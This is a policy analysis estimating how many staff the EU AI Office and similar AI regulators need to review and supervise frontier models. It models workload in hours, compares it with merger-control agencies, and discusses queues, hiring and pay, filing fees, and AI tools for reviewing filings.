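The EU's AI Office had about 85 staff in December 2024, around 30 of them working to implement the AI Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). By spring 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The total of 140 overstates the staff available for enforcement. The office's six units also cover subjects such as robotics, health and "AI for societal good", according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The two units that enforce the Act, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety, together had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in those units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

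The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no law to enforce, is larger, with around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. METR, the private evaluation group, has 30 staff.

American state offices are probably the smallest oversight bodies. California's Department of Justice requested eight staff under an earlier version of the state's law, who would supply 12,000 hours a year. The work in the California example above took 2,200 hours, or about one and a half people. The department's request also covered setting up the reporting system, which may explain part of the difference.

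### An estimate from hours

The staffing estimate for an AI authority starts from 40 new models in a year, the median forecast for 2027 at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It adds 58 models that the authority already supervises. This is three-quarters of the 77 that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2026, on the assumption that the other quarter are out of use.

The formula also needs a stage for assessing every new model, so the estimate includes one alongside the in-depth review of a few. Most merger filings get only a short reading, but a developer under the EU's Code of Practice sends the AI Office much more than a compute figure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a safety framework, which covers the developer's methods, and a separate report on each model with its test results and safeguards. Staff have to read these documents and judge whether the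 safeguards are adequate.

| Task | Models | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Assessment | 40 | 400 | 16,000 |
| In-depth review (10%) | 4 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Supervision of earlier models | 58 | 200 | 11,600 |
| **Total** | | | **41,200** |

Dividing the total hours by 1,500 working hours per person per year gives 27.5 people. All of the hours and the 10% escalation rate are assumptions. A 400-hour assessment takes one person about three months, an in-depth review takes two years, and supervising a model takes about seven weeks a year.

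If the authority used merger-style triage instead, it would do the same intake, send 2% of filings to in-depth review and do no supervision afterward. The work would take 1,600 + 0.02 × 40 × 3,000 = 4,000 hours, or 2.7 people. Both cases have 40 filings, so the difference between three people and 27 comes from the work the law requires officials to do on each model.

Neither figure includes management or support. The FTC budgets 451 people to work directly on competition cases and 149 in support, or about three to one. At that ratio, the 27.5 staff would become 36.5.

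The formula also leaves out work that doesn't begin with a filing. Suppose the authority handles five serious incidents a year at 1,000 hours each, sends 30 information requests at 100 hours each and answers ten rebuttals at 200 hours each. That adds 10,000 hours, or almost seven people, and brings the total, including support, to about 45. The AI Office has other duties too, such as handling complaints. The Digital Omnibus also put it in charge of AI systems whose supplier developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Christoph expects this to worsen its staff shortage.

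### How well published figures support the assumptions

Governments have published few figures for the hours this kind of work takes, but they have published costs, which can be converted to hours by assuming what an employee costs. The conversions below assume that an employee works 1,500 hours a year and costs £80,000 a year in Britain or A$200,000 in Australia.

| Input | Assumed | Nearest published figure |
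|---|---|---|
| Intake | 40 hours | 13 (FTC notification office); 38–56 (British screening cost) |
| Intake and assessment together | 440 hours | About 430 (Australian cost of a full notification) |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 2.1% (US mergers) to 28–42% (CFIUS) |
| In-depth review | 3,000 hours | 600–1,800 (British standard review); about 7,100 (Australian second phase) |
| Supervision | 200 hours a year | No close equivalent |

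The first two rows support the assumptions fairly well, though the match with the Australian cost is partly luck. If an Australian employee cost A$250,000, the figure would be about 340 hours.

The time an in-depth review takes is much less certain. A survey by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked 50 offices how many FTE they committed to examining a typical merger. Of the 40 that gave a number, 26 said one to two, ten said three to five, and four said five to ten. If they meant full years of work, 3,000 hours is at the top of the most common range. They may instead have meant the size of a team that worked for a few months, in which case the usual review took far fewer hours.

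The FTC's budget funds 224 merger enforcement staff, who supply 336,000 hours a year. If the FTC handled half of the 41 Second Requests in fiscal year 2025 and those staff did nothing else, each request would have taken about 16,400 hours. This is a ceiling, because the staff also do a lot of other work, including preliminary investigations and lawsuits. It still shows how much staff time a few contested cases can take, as does the British estimate of £509,000 for a very complex review, which converts to about 9,500 hours.

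Staffing estimates for supervision have the weakest evidence. An official might need to read one updated report a year for a model with few users and no incidents, while a leading model that broke into another company's systems might occupy several people for months.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were, starting from 27.5 people.

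| Input | Low value | Staff | High value | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 14 | 15 | 124 | 69 |
| Intake hours | 13 | 27 | 56 | 28 |
| Assessment hours | 100 | 19 | 1,000 | 43 |
| Escalation rate | 2% | 21 | 42% | 53 |
| In-depth hours | 600 | 21 | 7,100 | 38 |
| Models already supervised | 29 | 24 | 77 | 30 |
| Supervision hours per model | 50 | 22 | 1,000 | 58 |

The range for new models comes from the low and high cases for EU filings in 2027. The values for intake, escalation and in-depth hours come from the published figures, and the rest are guesses at plausible values.

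The time spent logging and reading filings has little effect on how many staff the authority would need. Even if each filing took 56 hours, the authority would need less than half a person more. With 40 filings, shortening the form would therefore save little staff time, although a better form could still help officials choose which models to review in depth.

The number of models affects staffing most, and the authority controls it only through the threshold. Supervision hours and the escalation rate matter next most, and the authority can partly control both. For example, it could closely supervise only the ten most capable models and check the rest once a year. At 1,000 hours for each of the ten and 50 for each of the other 48, supervision would take 12,400 hours, only slightly more than the original estimate.

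Changing every input at once is less informative. The authority needs two people if every input is at its low value and 385 if all are at their high values. A planner would do better to decide which tasks the law requires, then update the estimated hours after the first dozen cases.

The regulator also needs more staff as the number of models in use grows. If a quarter of the 98 models from the first year go out of use and 46 new ones arrive in 2028 (the middle case for EU filings), the work rises to about 48,700 hours, which takes five more people.

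### Why a team sized for the average falls behind

The 27.5 people could handle a year's work if it arrived evenly. But model releases cluster, partly because developers watch each other, and staff time left idle in quiet weeks cannot be used in busy ones.

Suppose a team can assess ten models a quarter, exactly enough for 40 a year, and the models arrive unevenly:

| Quarter | Models arriving | Waiting at the end, capacity 10 | Waiting at the end, capacity 12 |
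|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The smaller team has enough capacity to assess every model that arrives during the year, but it ends the year with five still waiting. It ran out of models to assess in the first quarter and lost time in which it could have assessed five. A fifth more capacity would clear the backlog by the end of the year. At 440 hours per model for intake and assessment, that means a little over two more people.

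Queues get worse quickly as a team approaches full capacity. For a single team that takes one case at a time, with cases arriving at random and varying randomly in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before work starts:

> average wait = average time per case × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of time the team is busy. If a case takes two weeks, the average wait is eight weeks when the team is busy 80% of the time, 18 weeks at 90% and 38 weeks at 95%. Waits would be shorter if several teams shared one queue, but they would rise in the same way as the teams got busier.

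A small increase in filings can therefore make waits much longer. A team that is 80% busy and gets 16% more work becomes 93% busy, and its average wait roughly triples. Similarly, filings in Britain rose by about 16% in 2025–26, and the number waiting for acceptance more than doubled. This similarity doesn't prove that a lack of staff was the cause, because the government could also have begun checking filings more carefully.

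In-depth reviews would be so few that their number would vary considerably from year to year. If each of 40 models has a 10% chance of needing one, the authority would average four reviews a year but get seven or more about one year in ten. Seven would add 9,000 hours of work, or six people. The actual variation would be larger, because one discovery, such as a new way around safeguards, could trigger reviews of several models at once.

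When workloads peak, officials put off work that has no legal deadline, as the fall in CFIUS's site visits suggests. In an AI authority, that would mostly be supervision. An authority can postpone supervision for a few weeks, but doing so all year would mean not supervising at all.

A long peak in filings can strain staff, as it did in American merger control. In early 2022, after a year in which reported deals more than doubled, the FTC's inspector general surveyed the agency's merger attorneys. In Katsaros's *OIG Survey of BC Attorneys on Their Merger Transactions Work* (2022), 67 of 79 respondents expressed concern about staffing, and only 19 found the pace of their assignments manageable. Almost 90% said their workload had increased significantly in two years. Six of the 37 who added comments mentioned trouble meeting the law's deadlines or other requirements. Fewer than half of the 181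 merger attorneys responded, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to reply. But even if none of the others were concerned about staffing, more than a third of all the merger attorneys were.

The FTC wrote around the same time that merger filings had nearly doubled in ten years while its competition bureau's staff had stayed almost flat, which forced "difficult triage decisions". The agency was asking Congress for money and had a reason to stress the shortage, but its account and the survey both suggest that limited staff was at least part of the reason Second Requests rose so much less than filings in 2021.

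An authority can prepare for peaks by asking developers for their release plans, training staff from other units to do assessments, and arranging to borrow outside experts. The AI Office can already call on its scientific panel for some of this. Emergency hiring won't help much, because recruitment takes longer than the peak lasts.

### Proposals for the AI Office

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, proposed in December 2024 that the two enforcing units have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He argued mainly by comparison with the British institute, which already had over 150 people and no law to implement, and with the 200 staff the Commission had promised for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also said the office needs expertise in every systemic risk, in law and in markets, and he expected advanced models to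 take up most of its capacity.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 full-time-equivalent staff for the safety unit and 200 in total for implementing the Act. They doubted that the EU could enforce the code with the resources it had. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 because it judged the projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement.

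| Proposal | Covers | Staff | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Both enforcing units | Over 200 | End of 2025 |
| Code of Practice experts | Safety unit | 100 | No date given |
| Code of Practice experts | All AI Act implementation | 200 | No date given |
| Pour Demain | Supervision of general-purpose models | At least 160 | 2030 |

If the new posts are filled, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half the number Voss wanted two years earlier.

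Comparisons with other bodies are weak evidence for any particular number of staff. The British institute does research and develops new tests, which is a different job from checking whether companies comply. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar comparison with METR, which needs 30 people to study mainly one class of risk, AI agents acting on their own. But METR's staff also invent methods that others can reuse, so its size doesn't show how many people it would take to check a fixed number of models.

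The proposals would give officials more time for each model. A safety unit of 100, with the FTC's share of support staff, would have about 75 people working directly on models, for a total of 113,000 hours a year. Spread over 98 models, that is 1,150 hours each, compared with 420 in the estimate above. If all the additional time went into assessing new models, each assessment would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time, instead of 400 hours. That is too long for reading a developer's report, but plausible if officials run their own tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

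The case for 100 or more staff therefore depends on whether the AI Office should test models itself. If it relies on developers' reports and outside evaluators, the 71 people in the two units could probably supervise systemic-risk models, at least for now. If the EU wants to check the most important claims independently, it needs several times as many specialists, plus computing power for them. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unclear how the AI Office will get that computing power, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

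### Hiring and pay

A regulator with money for new posts may still struggle to fill them. In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The following spring it had just over 140. Transformer reported that hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant nine months after applications closed, although the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, by the time enforcement began.

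The pool of candidates is also small. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. According to Transformer, at least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical staff, converted to dollars:

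| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, some above $724,000 |

The pay gap between the AI Office and the British institute is probably smaller than it looks, because EU officials pay little tax. It also applies mainly to technical staff. The institute offers policy officers $49,000 to $74,000, which is less than the AI Office offers, and the two pay lawyers about the same. An authority that cannot pay engineers more could use lawyers and policy staff for intake and compliance checks, and save its few engineers for assessments and in-depth reviews.

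Support staff are cheaper still. In the FTC survey, ten of the 37 attorneys who wrote comments asked for more support, especially paralegals. If a quarter of the 400 hours in an assessment were clerical work, such as checking that a report is complete, giving that work to assistants would free 4,000 hours of specialists' time a year, equivalent to almost three people.

Governments also compete with each other for specialists. Germany's draft law proposed 100 FTE for its national AI authority, and each of the other EU countries needs its own. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* explains that Poland chose to create one new regulator instead of spreading the work over existing ones, partly because its agencies would otherwise bid against each other for the same few specialists. The new regulator will still draw on the same pool as Brussels and the other national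 authorities.

### Fees and budgets

US merger filing fees bring in far more than it costs to review the filings. The FTC expects $286 million from these fees in fiscal year 2027, about two-thirds of its budget request, and the law gives the DOJ an equal share. The FTC's notification office costs $4.8 million, and all of the agency's direct merger work costs about $68 million. Most of the FTC's fee money therefore pays for other work, including consumer protection.

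Fees rise and fall with the number of deals. The FTC's fee estimate for 2027 is $24 million below the one it used for 2026. A drop in fees does not automatically shrink the agency, because Congress sets the total and general tax money makes up the difference. CFIUS works similarly on a smaller scale. It expects $21 million in fees, of which $16 million would go to the Treasury and pay for 68 of its 138 staff.

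Fee income does not protect an agency from politics either. The administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have cut 25 FTE from the FTC's notification office and merger enforcement combined, according to Epstein Becker Green. Congress then approved $383.6 million and 1,100 FTE for the whole agency, 83 FTE fewer than the FTC now requests for 2027. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the earlier low request showed that Republicans disliked the agency's direction under the previous administration, MLex (2026) reports. An AI authority could lose staff for the same reason while filings are rising.

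A fee for AI filings would be much higher than the $35,000 minimum for a merger, because far fewer companies would share the cost. At the FTC's average of $354,000 per competition employee, including support costs, the estimated 36.5 staff would cost about $12.9 million a year. If the authority charged for the work each model causes, the fee would be about $230,000 for a new model, plus $63,000 a year for each model under supervision. The $230,000 fee is about 3% of the $7 million it costs to rent computing power for a 10^25 FLOP training run, and would be negligible for the largest developers.

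The yearly charge matters because supervision takes over a quarter of the hours, and a filing fee alone would leave the authority short of money as the number of models it supervised grew. The yearly charge would be hard to collect for a model that people can still download after its developer has closed. A charge per developer, like the ones in New York and Illinois, is easier to administer, but a small company with one model would pay as much as Google unless the charge rose with revenue.

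### Using AI to review filings

AI tools could reduce the hours staff spend reading, comparing and summarizing documents. If they halved the time for intake and assessment, the estimate would fall by 8,800 hours, reducing the staff needed from 27.5 people to about 22. If they also halved the time for in-depth review and supervision, it would fall to 14 people. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has published a measured saving for this kind of work.

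Companies can use the same tools to write more. The DOJ's Antitrust Division reviewed 146 terabytes of data in fiscal year 2023 and 343 in 2025, while the number of reported mergers rose by only 11%. The division attributes the long-term growth in data to electronic communication and says the cost of review has risen with it. An AI authority should limit the length of reports and require a standard format, because companies may otherwise file longer reports as review gets faster.

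The authority also has to buy the tools and train people to use them. Fewer than a third of the FTC attorneys in the 2022 survey thought their technology was good enough for reviewing merger documents. Unlike a merger agency, the authority may also find that the best reviewing tool comes from the company whose model is under review. It could use a competitor's model instead, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would also keep the developer's secrets inside the agency. Before relying on either, officials should insert known errors into old reports and measure how many the tool finds.
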